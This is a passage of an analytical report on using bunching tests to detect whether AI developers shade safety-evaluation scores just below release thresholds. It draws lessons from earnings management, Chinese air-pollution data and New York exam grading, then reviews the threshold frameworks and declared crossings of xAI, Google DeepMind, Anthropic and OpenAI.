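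A simulation by Bugni and Canay suggests that a test can use so few observations without losing much power. They drew 1,000 observations from a bell curve centred on the threshold and moved some of those just above it, about four on average, to just below, as a developer would to get its scores under the threshold. At the 10% significance level, their test detected the change 25% of the time, McCrary's 17% and that of Cattaneo and colleagues 11%. With 5,000 observations, of which about 20 moved, the figures were 64%, 50% and 33%. McCrary's test did better in several of their other simulations, so the ranking depends on the shape of the distribution.

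### Scores that take only a few values

All of these tests work less well on short evaluations because the scores are discrete. On a 45-question evaluation, the scores nearest a threshold would take only two or three values, with many ties. Frandsen (2017), in *Party Bias in Union Representation Elections*, warns that conventional tests can perform poorly on such data and proposes one that works directly with discrete values.

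Frandsen's test uses the number of observations at the threshold and at the values immediately below and above it. If the probabilities of these three values lie on a straight line, the middle one is the average of its neighbours, and so a third of the sum of all three. Given the total number of observations at the three values, the number at the threshold then follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/3. Burgstahler and Dichev make the same comparison between a bin and its neighbours, but use a normal approximation instead of exact probabilities.

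For an AI risk score, the test should look for an excess of models at the highest score below the limit. If the limit is 50% of 45 questions, that score is 22 correct answers. Suppose that ten models would honestly score 21, ten would score 22 and ten would score 23, but developers lower five of the 23s to 22. The counts become 10, 15 and 5. If all three scores were equally likely, the probability of 15 or more of the 30 models scoring 22 would be 4.3%. If developers lower only four scores, the probability is 9.0%, which is not significant at the 5% level.

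A real distribution may curve, so the analyst can allow for some departure from the straight line. In Frandsen's code for the test, *Tests for Manipulation of Discrete Running Variable*, a number K sets the allowance. The binomial probability for the middle value may then lie anywhere between (1−K)/(3−K) and (1+K)/(3+K). This means that, without manipulation, the probability at the middle value may differ from the average of its neighbours by up to a proportion K of that average. With K at 0.1, it may be up to 10% higher or lower, and the binomial probability may range from 0.31 to 0.35. The smooth hill with counts of 60, 100 and 60, for which the Burgstahler–Dichev statistic was misleading, would need a K of about 0.67 to count as ordinary curvature. The analyst cannot determine from the three counts how large K should be.

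The code lists only the scores that occur in the data, which matters when the collection is small. If shading had left no models at 23, the code would skip that score and use the next one that some model achieved, so the comparison would miss the clearest possible gap. An analyst with sparse data should add the missing scores by hand, each with a count of zero.

Frandsen applied his test to American elections in which workers vote on whether to unionize, where the tally is a whole number. He found evidence of manipulation in close elections. The manipulation favoured employers when Republicans controlled the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that runs these elections, and unions otherwise. Rosenman and Rajkumar suggest that his test may be preferable to McCrary's when a score has only a moderate number of distinct values. Many AI evaluations produce such scores.

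### A steep slope can look like a jump

A density can fall very steeply at the threshold without jumping. Any test has to use observations some distance from the threshold, and over that distance a steep slope and a jump look alike. As Bugni and Canay point out, for any given sample size there is a continuous density so steep that a test can't distinguish it from one that jumps.

They measured the problem on simulated scores between −1 and 1. The density was 0.75 on the left and 0.25 on the right, and it fell in a straight line, with no jump, across a narrow strip centred on the threshold. The tests were set to reject 10% of the time when there is no jump, so any figure far above 10% in this table means too many false alarms.

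| Observations | Width of the strip | McCrary | Cattaneo and colleagues | Bugni and Canay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 12% | 9% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 48% | 24% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 85% | 60% | 36% |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 100% | 94% | 37% |

McCrary's test performed worse with five times as much data. It still used roughly a third of the observations, which stretched well beyond the strip, so the larger sample strengthened the apparent evidence for the wrong answer. Bugni and Canay's test raised fewer false alarms because it used observations closer to the threshold, but its false alarm rate of 36% is still far too high.

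The simple binomial test has the same weakness. If a sloping density gives each nearby score a 60% chance of being on the safe side without any shading, five out of five will be safe 7.8% of the time, although the test gives 3.1%. At a 70% chance, the true figure is 17%. AI risk scores could easily slope this way if developers set their limits somewhat above what most of their models score, because honest results would then become less common closer to the limit.

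### Manipulation in both directions can cancel out

A density test detects a surplus on one side of the cutoff, so it can miss manipulation that moves equal numbers each way. McCrary's example is a school that sends pupils to summer classes if they fail an exam. Suppose the classes help half of the pupils and harm the other half, and the teachers can tell which pupils are in which half. They fail some pupils who had just passed and would benefit, and pass an equal number who had just failed and would be harmed. Even if the teachers alter many marks this way, the number on each side of the cutoff doesn't change, so the density stays smooth. But a researcher studying the classes would wrongly conclude that they help pupils on average.

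McCrary therefore expects the test to be informative when everyone who manipulates the number moves it in the same direction. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* likewise treats the test as able to detect harmful manipulation only under an additional assumption. Assuming a single direction is reasonable for company profits, because few firms want to turn a small profit into a small loss.

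The assumption that developers all shift scores in the same direction is also reasonable for most AI risk scores, though less certain. A developer that had already decided on stronger safeguards might prefer a result just over the limit to justify their cost. If some developers raised scores for that reason while others lowered them to avoid new restrictions, a pooled histogram could look smooth. Testing each developer separately would expose the two patterns, but each test would have fewer scores.

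## When does a cluster at a threshold show manipulation?

Manipulation is only one possible cause of a jump in the density at a threshold. Accounting researchers still disagree about what causes the shortage of small losses. Researchers found similar clusters in data on air pollution in China and school exams in New York, but they also had outside evidence that confirmed people had tampered with the numbers.

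### Do scaling and sample selection create the earnings gap?

Durtschi and Easton argued in 2005 and 2009 that researchers had created the gap at zero by dividing each firm's profit by its market value and by leaving out firms with no recorded share price.

Investors tend to pay less for a firm that loses money, so a loss divided by market value is usually further from zero than a profit of the same size. Suppose one firm earns $10,000 and another loses $10,000, and investors value the first at $5 million and the second at $2.5 million. The profit becomes 0.002 of market value and the loss becomes −0.004. In a histogram with bins 0.0025 wide, the profit falls in the bin next to zero, but the loss falls one bin further away. If this happened at thousands of firms, it would produce a gap just below zero without any earnings management. Durtschi and Easton found that firms with a small profit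 per share did have higher share prices than firms with a small loss, and that a histogram of profit per share had no gap.

Dechow and colleagues had already noticed that the ratio of firms just above zero profit to firms just below depends on how profit is scaled. When they divided profit by market value, the first bin above zero contained 2.30 times as many firms as the first bin below. The ratio was 1.81 for profit in dollars and 1.18 for profit per share.

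Burgstahler and Chuk replied with about 150,000 annual results from 1990 to 2009, which they sorted into four equal groups by share price. Share prices differed significantly between firms with small profits and firms with small losses only in the cheapest group, where shares cost less than $2.50. That group contributed about 10% of the gap at zero. Durtschi and Easton's mechanism can't explain the other 90%, because it came from firms whose share prices were not significantly different on either side of zero. Roychowdhury also found a jump at zero when he divided profits by total assets instead of market value.

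Burgstahler and Chuk attribute the missing gap in profit per share to the bin width, as they did for profits in dollars. The bins were one cent wide whatever the share price. With wider bins for more expensive shares, a gap appeared in all three of the higher-priced groups. The number of firms also jumped at round numbers, from 10 cents a share up to a dollar. Significantly fewer firms than expected fell just short at seven of the ten round numbers, and significantly more than expected reached the round number at nine. Different pricing of profits and losses can't explain a jump at 40 cents, because every firm near that point has made a profit.

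The objection about missing share prices is partly correct. Firms without a recorded price include a large proportion of small losses, so adding them to the sample weakens the gap. Burgstahler and Chuk use an example to explain why leaving them out doesn't create it. Suppose 75 firms with share prices report a small loss and 175 report a small profit, while firms without share prices split evenly, 125 and 125. Pooling them gives 200 small losses and 300 small profits, so the ratio of small profits to small losses falls from 2.3 to 1.5, but the gap among firms with share prices is unchanged. Burgstahler and Chuk also grouped firms by sales, which let them keep those without share prices, and the gap remained highly significant in the three groups with larger sales.

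Burgstahler and Chuk make the stronger argument. Durtschi and Easton showed that some ways of drawing the histogram hide the gap, but they did not show that the usual way creates it. However, Burgstahler and Chuk chose bin widths to match the amount by which they thought firms could manage their earnings. That choice makes the gap easier to see, though it could hardly create one at exactly zero in three separate groups of firms.

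### Did accounting estimates move firms across zero?

A real gap could still have causes other than earnings management. Dechow and colleagues looked for signs of it in accruals, the difference between a firm's profit and its cash flow. When the December firm in the introduction lowered its estimate of unpaid bills, its accruals rose by as much as its profit. Discretionary accruals are the part of accruals that a statistical model can't explain from factors such as sales, equipment and growth, and researchers use them as a rough measure of managers' judgement. If firms crossed zero by changing their estimates, those with small profits should have higher discretionary accruals than those with small losses.

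The sample had 47,847 annual results from 1988 to 2000, including 1,646 profits of less than 1% of market value and 797 losses of similar size. Discretionary accruals averaged 2.2% of assets among the small profits and 1.7% among the small losses. This difference was not significant; a significant one would have been about 0.7 percentage points or more. The average for other firms was about zero, so firms with small losses also seemed to be pushing their profits up.

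Dechow and colleagues then dropped every firm with positive discretionary accruals. The ratio of the count in the first bin above zero to the count in the first bin below rose slightly, from 2.30 to 2.45. It should have fallen if generous accrual estimates had caused the gap.

Either accounting estimates were not the main cause of the gap, or the model was too crude to detect them. In support of the model, Dechow and colleagues examined 48 cases in which the US securities regulator had accused firms of inflating their profits, and found them most common in the tenth of the sample with the highest discretionary accruals. But even the best version of the model explained only about 20% of the variation in accruals, so the unexplained part must reflect much besides managers' judgement. The study weakens the claim that accounting estimates cause the gap but doesn't rule it out.

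Dechow and colleagues also found a flaw in one test for manipulation. The test subtracts discretionary accruals from each firm's profit to estimate what the firm would have reported without manipulation. The gap in the histogram then disappears, but it also disappeared when they subtracted random numbers with the same average and variance as the accruals. Any random variation blurs a jump, so a smooth histogram after this correction is not evidence that firms manipulated their profits.

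Dechow and colleagues extended the slope of the histogram across zero and estimated that 85% to 90% of the firms with small profits would have been there by chance. At most 10% to 15% had managed their earnings to avoid a loss, so someone who accused every firm with a small profit would be wrong at least 85% of the time.

### Taxes and other innocent causes

Beaver, McNichols and Nelson suggested in 2007 that taxes and one-off items explain part of the gap. Suppose that firms pay 35% tax on profits and get no refund on losses. Pre-tax profits between zero and $100,000 then become after-tax profits between zero and $65,000, while losses don't change. The same number of firms now falls in a range 65% as wide, so the density just above zero is 1/0.65, or about 1.5, times the density just below. With enough data, a density test would detect this jump even though every firm reported honestly.

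Roychowdhury summarises an earlier draft as arguing that one-off losses vary more than one-off gains. A firm that writes off a failed factory is likely to end up far below zero instead of just below it, which leaves fewer firms with small losses. Dechow and colleagues add that accounting rules have a similar effect, because a firm has to record the expected loss on a failing asset immediately but spreads an expected gain over the years in which it earns the money.

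Stock exchanges may also contribute to the shortage of small losses, because they have often preferred to list profitable firms. On the New York Stock Exchange, small profits outnumbered small losses by 2.68 to 1 until the exchange relaxed its profit requirement at the end of 1995, and by 1.76 to 1 afterwards. The imbalance was also larger among firms listed for two years or less, but it persisted among firms listed for more than twenty years, so Dechow and colleagues regard listing rules as a partial explanation.

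Taxes, write-offs and listing rules all work differently for profits and losses, so each could add to a gap at zero. None of them explains why firms also avoid falling just short of last year's profit or of a round number of cents per share. The most likely reason is that managers want to reach those figures, and it would be strange if they didn't also want to avoid a loss.

### What happened after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act

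The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on US company accounts and audits. Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson reported in 2015 that the gap at zero disappeared after the Act. According to Burgstahler and Chuk, Gilliam and colleagues found no matching change in the scaling and selection effects that Durtschi and Easton had blamed for the gap. If those effects had caused the gap before 2002, they should have continued to cause it. The same reasoning counts against taxes as the cause, because firms still paid them after the Act.

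But the gap was already shrinking before the Act. In the annual figures from Dechow and colleagues, the ratio of small profits to small losses peaked at 4.26 in 1991 and had fallen to 1.31 by 2000. Meanwhile, the ratio of firms that narrowly beat the analysts' forecast to firms that narrowly missed it rose from 1.21 in 1989 to 1.98 in 2001. Managers may have begun to care more about meeting forecasts and less about avoiding small losses, in which case the Act explains only part of the decline.

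The gap may not have vanished completely either. Lahr's count of significant years implies that the Burgstahler–Dichev test gave significant results in at least four of the eight years from 2003 to 2010, although his own test gave none after 2003.

### Changing the report or changing the business

A manager who wants to report a higher profit can change the report, for example by choosing a more generous estimate, or change the business. Roychowdhury uses the term "real activities manipulation" for departures from normal business practice that managers make to reach a profit target. He examines temporary price discounts, overproduction, and cuts to spending such as research and advertising.

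Overproduction can raise reported profit because accountants spread fixed costs over all the units a factory makes. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $1 million and sells 100,000 units a year. If it makes 100,000 units, each carries $10 of fixed cost, and the whole $1 million counts against this year's profit. If it makes 125,000 units, each carries only $8. The 25,000 unsold units then hold $200,000 of the fixed cost as inventory, so this year's profit is $200,000 higher before any extra production and storage costs. Sales are unchanged, and every figure in the firm's accounts is accurate.

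Roychowdhury studied 21,758 annual results from 1987 to 2001, of which 503 showed a profit of less than 0.5% of assets. Cash flow for these 503 averaged 4.5% of assets, against 6.5% for the rest, and spending on research, advertising and administration averaged 37%, against 44%. Struggling firms might cut spending anyway, so he also estimated what was normal for each firm's industry, year and sales. He concluded that firms had used all three methods to avoid losses. This may be why Dechow and colleagues found so little sign of manipulation in accruals. In surveys, financial executives said they were more willing to change operations than accruals, and Roychowdhury suggests that auditors and regulators are less likely to question operational changes.

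Firms can also avoid a loss honestly, by working towards a profit target. A firm could turn a small loss into a profit of $50,000 by changing an accounting estimate, putting off a repair or winning an extra customer. A bunching test uses only the final figure, so it can't tell which of these the firm did.

The sharpness of the cluster is a partial clue to its cause. Rough control over a result produces a broad hump in the histogram instead of a sudden jump, and changes to a business usually have less predictable effects than changes to an estimate. This clue is weak for company profits, because managers who can see almost the whole year's results in December can cut spending by roughly the amount they need.

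An AI developer could bring a score just under a limit by training the model further or by choosing a favourable prompt. Only the training could make the model safer, because choosing a prompt changes only the report.

### Air pollution in Chinese cities

China's central government judged local officials partly on how many "blue-sky days" their city had, meaning days when its self-reported pollution index was no higher than the limit of 100. In 2008, Andrews first drew public attention to the large number of Beijing readings that fell just below the limit.

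Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily readings for 2001 to 2010, up to about 3,650 per city, and ran McCrary's test on each city separately. For PM10, which caused most days over the limit, 61 of the 111 cities had a significantly higher density of readings just below the limit than just above it. At the 5% significance level, chance alone should produce about six. The jumps were also more common where the incentive was stronger. The test found the same pattern in only 26 cities for sulphur dioxide, which rarely put a day over the limit, and found almost no jumps at two other concentrations that had no official importance.

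They tested the concentrations because the official index could mislead. The formula that converts sulphur dioxide concentrations into index values changes at 100, so even unmanipulated readings would be about three times as dense just above 100 as just below. As in the tax example, values on one side of the threshold are squeezed into a smaller space. Here that raises the density on the polluted side, which can hide manipulation. In one comparison, the test detected suspicious sulphur dioxide figures in 19 cities using concentrations, but in only four using the index.

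A city could also have met the limit by closing factories or restricting traffic. Ghanem and Zhang do not count this as manipulation, because it does clean the air for a while. They argue that it would not produce a jump. The daily figure is an average over several monitoring stations and depends on the weather and thousands of pollution sources, so no city can control it precisely enough to land just below the limit. Temporary closures should therefore produce a broad hump of cleaner days, and a sharp jump suggests that someone changed the figures.

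As a further check, Ghanem and Zhang compared neighbouring cities on days when both had the same weather and the same visibility, which is recorded by weather stations with no stake in a city's pollution score. In nine of the 13 pairs, the two cities reported different pollution levels on matching days. Most of the differences occurred in clear, still weather, when residents are least likely to notice a false figure. In one set of weather conditions, Xi'an reported almost no days with an index between 100 and 125. They still called their evidence "suggestive", because they had no independent pollution readings covering all the cities and years.

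*Turning a Blind Eye?* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2018) measured manipulation by estimating what the readings near the limit would have been without it. On average, cities had manipulated 3.1% of their blue-sky days, or about 8.5 days a year. The figure was about 1.1 percentage points higher where the city's Communist Party secretary had attended an elite university. Among these officials, manipulation was also associated with promotion, which is consistent with career incentives motivating it.

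The most direct confirmation came when China automated its monitoring stations. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city's changeover. The equipment that measured PM10 stayed the same, but the stations began sending their data to the central government in real time. Previously, a city could leave out the most polluted hours because a daily average required only 12 hours of readings. The new minimum was 20 hours.

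Reported PM10 immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, about a third of the average level after automation. Satellite measurements of haze did not jump at the same time, so the air had probably not become dirtier. Greenstone and colleagues examined 74 cities individually and found a significant increase in 33. RT Magazine's *Local Monitoring Stations Under-Report Air Pollution in China* describes a separate comparison, which found significant differences between local government monitors and those at US embassies and consulates in five large cities.

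The rise of 35 micrograms suggests that the cluster had revealed only a small part of the manipulation. The estimate of 8.5 days a year covers only days when the true reading was slightly over the limit. Ghanem and Zhang point out that a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading would shift its whole distribution without creating a jump. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because they cover different years and partly different cities, but Greenstone and colleagues also conclude that manipulation went well beyond the threshold.

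The tampering continued after monitoring was automated. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports that authorities in Xi'an arrested five environmental officials for interfering with air-quality detectors, including by stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes.

### New York's Regents exams

New York schools used to grade their own students' Regents exams, the state's high school exit exams. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues found in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* that teachers had systematically raised scores just below important cutoffs. In the working-paper version, they estimated that teachers inflated about 40% of the scores near the cutoffs.

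A cluster of scores just above a pass mark could have an innocent explanation, since some students may study only as much as they need to pass. Fordham Institute's *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation in New York* describes a series of reforms that made it possible to check. The reforms centralized grading, and the tampering appeared to end soon afterwards. Students still had the same reasons to study for a pass, but their own teachers no longer controlled the marks, so the disappearance of the cluster suggests that the grading had caused it. The later exams also give researchers a set of scores without manipulation, which nobody has for company profits.

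The motive may have been kindness. The Fordham Institute's account describes a possible "cultural norm" in which schools spared students the consequences of failing. Dee and colleagues found that an inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10 points.

### What made the evidence convincing

The estimates of manipulation in this table have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly. The 3.1% is a share of all blue-sky days in a year, while the 40% is a share of scores close to a cutoff.

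| Reported figure | Estimated share manipulated | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US company profits | At most 10–15% of small profits | The gap faded, but began to do so before the 2002 reform |
| PM10 in Chinese cities | 3.1% of blue-sky days | Reported pollution jumped after automation, while satellite readings did not |
| New York Regents exams | About 40% of scores near the cutoffs | The cluster disappeared after grading reforms |

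Unlike many AI developers, the people who reported the pollution and exam figures had not chosen the threshold, so they couldn't have placed it to suit the results they expected. Companies in the earnings studies couldn't have done so either, because the threshold is always zero.

A large sample makes a chance result less likely and allows more checks. Ghanem and Zhang could test each city separately, look for jumps at concentrations that nobody cared about, and compare a pollutant that often broke the limit with one that rarely did. Burgstahler and Chuk could divide their firms into groups and show that the gap did not come from the cheapest shares. With a few dozen observations, an analyst might still find a cluster but could not run most of these checks.

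Outside evidence is needed to tell whether a report changed or the thing it measures did. This can be a second measurement, such as a satellite reading, or a new rule that removes the opportunity to manipulate without affecting much else. New York's grading change gave unusually clear evidence because it altered who marked the exams but not the students' incentives. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act gives less clear evidence because it came during a decline that had already begun, when firms were also paying more attention to analysts' forecasts. There is also no independent figure for what a firm would have reported without earnings management, because auditors start from the firm's own records and have to accept a range of reasonable estimates.

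## Which AI safety thresholds can a score be measured against?

A bunching test needs pairs, each made up of a numeric threshold for one evaluation and the developer's published score on that evaluation. In an earnings study, every firm reports a profit that can be compared with the same benchmark, zero. AI developers publish many thresholds and scores, but often the two can't be paired.

Thresholds differ in how much the decision depends on a score. A few are numeric limits that a model must meet before release. Others are evaluation thresholds, where the developer weighs the score alongside other evidence. Many of the best known are described only in words, and the developer's experts judge whether a model has reached them.

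### Numeric limits on release

The clearest numeric limits come from xAI, which makes the Grok models. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August 2025, the company set two conditions for deploying a model:

- It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The questions come from an internal set that xAI developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio.
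- It must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public evaluation that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

The score directly determines whether a model meets xAI's condition, which requires a dishonesty rate below 50%. If a model scored exactly 50%, xAI would have to train it further, add safeguards or break its own rule.

Both limits apply to a model's behavior rather than its capabilities. A model capable of explaining how to grow a dangerous virus can still meet the 5% limit if it refuses to do so or if a filter blocks the question. xAI uses such filters, so it could legitimately get under the limit by improving one. Outsiders can check the MASK result by running the evaluation, but they can't repeat the other test because its questions are private.

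In the same document, xAI named four evaluations of dangerous knowledge and skills, including a virology test and a set of 40 hacking challenges. It planned to add more thresholds later but set none for these four, so their scores can't form usable pairs.

The first scores may have influenced the limits. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the same date as the framework, and customers were already using Grok 4 by then. xAI could have known the model's scores when it published the limits, though that doesn't show that it fitted the limits to them. The limits were already public when xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) appeared a month later. That card's results come from a near-final version of the model, which may differ slightly from the released one.

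### Evaluation thresholds that feed a wider judgement

Anthropic uses evaluation thresholds in the system cards for its Claude models. The *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers ten kinds of test related to biological weapons. Two are red-teaming exercises, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model and then judge how useful it was. The other eight, including virology tasks and an attempt to evade the screening of DNA orders, can produce a score to compare with a numerical threshold.

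No single score determines Anthropic's decision, which weakens the incentive to understate any one of them. Lowering a result from 52% to 49% may change nothing if seven other results support the opposite conclusion. A developer could also understate the risk in its overall judgement without changing any score, and a bunching test would not detect that.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also uses scores as one input among several. Its main thresholds are "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Below each one is an alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the process:

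1. Google runs "early warning evaluations" on a new model.
2. It compares the evidence with the alert threshold. The purpose of this threshold is to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment.
3. If the model has reached the alert threshold, experts judge how close it is to the critical level and Google prepares a response plan.
4. If the model has reached the critical level, Google writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body then decides whether to release the model.

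Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies this process to cyber attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google judged that this put Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold. It then looked at preliminary results from 13 harder challenges, each simulating an attack from start to finish. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google concluded that it was still below the critical level.

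Google ran the first of these tests in a way that made a high score more likely, even though a high score is the worse result for Google. It gave the model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted one success as a solution. Two of the 11 solutions relied on unintended shortcuts, but Google's experts counted them because they thought the model could probably have solved both challenges in the intended way. A developer trying to keep its score down could have justified excluding those two and reporting nine.

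The result still can't form a usable pair of score and threshold, because the main text of the report gives no number for the alert threshold. Google says the rise from 6 to 11 challenges took Gemini 3 Pro above it, which suggests a threshold between 7 and 11. But Google also reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached an alert threshold for cyber attacks, which suggests 6 or lower. Both statements could be true, because Google revised its framework and retired some of its older cyber tests. The margin could therefore be anywhere from zero to five or more challenges.

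For other risks, Google describes the margin only in words. It says Gemini 3 Pro was "substantially below" the alert threshold for AI research and that its results on manipulating people were not near an alert threshold.

Google still withholds some of the thresholds that would help with a bunching test. It states in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, its most advanced model of autumn 2026, that red-team results met "required launch thresholds". The blogger thezvi quotes this line with unease in *Gemini 4 Argon* and complains that the accompanying safety report often gives scores without a way to interpret them.

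Google may also update the alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable. This is reasonable for a warning system, which is of little use if it warns too early. But a bunching test assumes that the threshold stays fixed while people adjust the scores.

### Thresholds in words

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, and defines both in words. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, explains what Critical means for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find new security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance at each stage.

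That description can't be converted into a percentage on a set of hacking challenges, because someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how much protection counts as "well-protected". OpenAI first judged that its model GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level, then gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations before concluding that it did. The scores influenced the decision, but the model did not have to stay below any single score.

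Google also defines its critical levels in words rather than numbers. A model reaches the cyber level, for instance, if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind acknowledges in its 2026 framework that its assessments will often be partly subjective. METR notes that most developers' policies compare evaluation results with capability thresholds. When a threshold is defined in words, however, the developer decides what result would be enough to meet it.

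A verbal threshold may include a number and still have no corresponding test score. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes an Anthropic threshold that concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In a stock market filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. A bunching test can't use a forecast like the one in the filing, because it provides no score to plot in a histogram.

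### The "cannot rule out" rule

A developer may treat a threshold as reached without a score above it. Google labels a model "cannot rule out being at the CCL", meaning the critical capability level, if the evidence doesn't exclude that possibility, and then applies safeguards accordingly. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4. In a passage that Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes, it stated that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". (ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for a level of risk and the safeguards that go with it.)

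The rule reverses the burden of proof by having the developer ask whether it can be confident that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, rather than whether the model certainly has. This changes the score at which the decision changes.

Suppose a model scores 45% on a hypothetical evaluation with 100 questions and a threshold of 50%. The standard error of this score is √(0.45 × 0.55/100), or about five percentage points. To check with 95% confidence that the model's true rate is below 50%, the developer adds 1.645 standard errors to the score. This gives 53%, which is above the threshold, so the developer can't rule out a crossing. It could do so only if the model scored 41% or lower.

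In this example, the developer would gain by lowering a score from 43% to 41%, but not from 52% to 49%, because both of those results lead to the same decision. Any cluster would therefore lie at or just below 41%, and a test centred on 50% would be in the wrong place. The working threshold also depends on the number of questions, and would be about 47% with 1,000 questions. Pooling evaluations of different lengths would therefore spread out the cluster, even if the analyst first converted every score into a margin.

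Real developers don't reduce the decision to a formula like this. Google's safety margin also allows for the limits of its evaluations and its assumptions about how someone might misuse a model. These uncertainties are harder to measure than the chance variation in a score, so an outsider can't calculate Google's working threshold.

The rule also lets a developer avoid a crossing by finding more evidence. Google could not initially rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After further analysis, it concluded that the model had not. That analysis may have been sound, but if a developer biased its analysis to avoid a crossing, the reported scores would not change and a bunching test could not detect the bias.

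### Crossings that developers declared

OpenAI and Google have repeatedly announced that their own models had reached a threshold, or that they would treat them as if they had.

| Date | Model | Threshold | What the developer concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry | Treated as reached, as a precaution |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google's alert thresholds for cyber attacks and weapons | Alert thresholds reached, critical levels not reached |
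| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google's alert threshold for cyber attacks | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity | Treated as reached, as a precaution |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | Reached |

The date for Deep Think is the date of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro had also reached the cyber alert threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it too, but not the critical level, according to a passage from its model card reproduced by the policy tracker ConductAtlas. thezvi reports that Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached several thresholds. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, up from High for its predecessor.

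These announcements show that developers do not keep every model under every threshold. The precautionary cases are the strongest evidence. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, so it could have defended classifying the model below High.

The announcements are weaker evidence about how developers report results close to a numeric limit. If the limit were 50%, a developer might be able to lower a result from 52% to 49%, but hardly from 90% to 49%. A developer that lowered only close results would still have to announce the clear ones, and 11 out of 12 hacking challenges looks fairly clear.

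In these cases, developers could also report that a model had crossed a threshold and still release it. Reaching an alert threshold leads to more analysis, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro after it reached one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers despite its Critical rating. The model is designed to find and exploit security flaws, so a high rating might even help sell it. By contrast, a model that fails a limit like xAI's is not supposed to go on sale.

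### How the thresholds have changed

xAI kept its two numeric limits in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, and repeated its plan to add more. Six months later it went in the opposite direction. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, has no numeric limit on any page and doesn't mention MASK. xAI now reviews "risk tiers" that it doesn't define, adds unspecified safety margins and makes "an overall judgment" on all the evidence.

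The 2026 framework allows expert red-teaming and other evidence, which could reveal dangers that two evaluations miss. But outsiders can no longer tell from a published score whether a model has met xAI's conditions. Grok models that xAI assesses under this framework can't add usable pairs unless the company publishes limits elsewhere.

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. In a list of complaints included in thezvi's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin objects that the new version abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. If he is right, crossing a threshold now has milder consequences for Anthropic, so it has less reason to adjust a score to stay under one. An analyst should therefore analyze scores from before and after February 2026 separately.

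Under the new policy, Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal on 6 October 2026 and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October. The goal applies to Anthropic's own work, so it doesn't provide a threshold for a model's score. An archive like this one is still useful, because a bunching test has to compare each score with the threshold in force at the time, which is only possible if developers keep old versions public.

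Google published version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025 and version 3.1 in April 2026. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for weapons under the rules before version 3.0. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under version 3.0, although it did notably better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about the same on a virology test. Google explained that it now puts more weight on the additional harm a model might cause in the real world and less on capability alone. That may well be a better measure, but the change put Gemini 3 Pro below the threshold without any fall in these scores.

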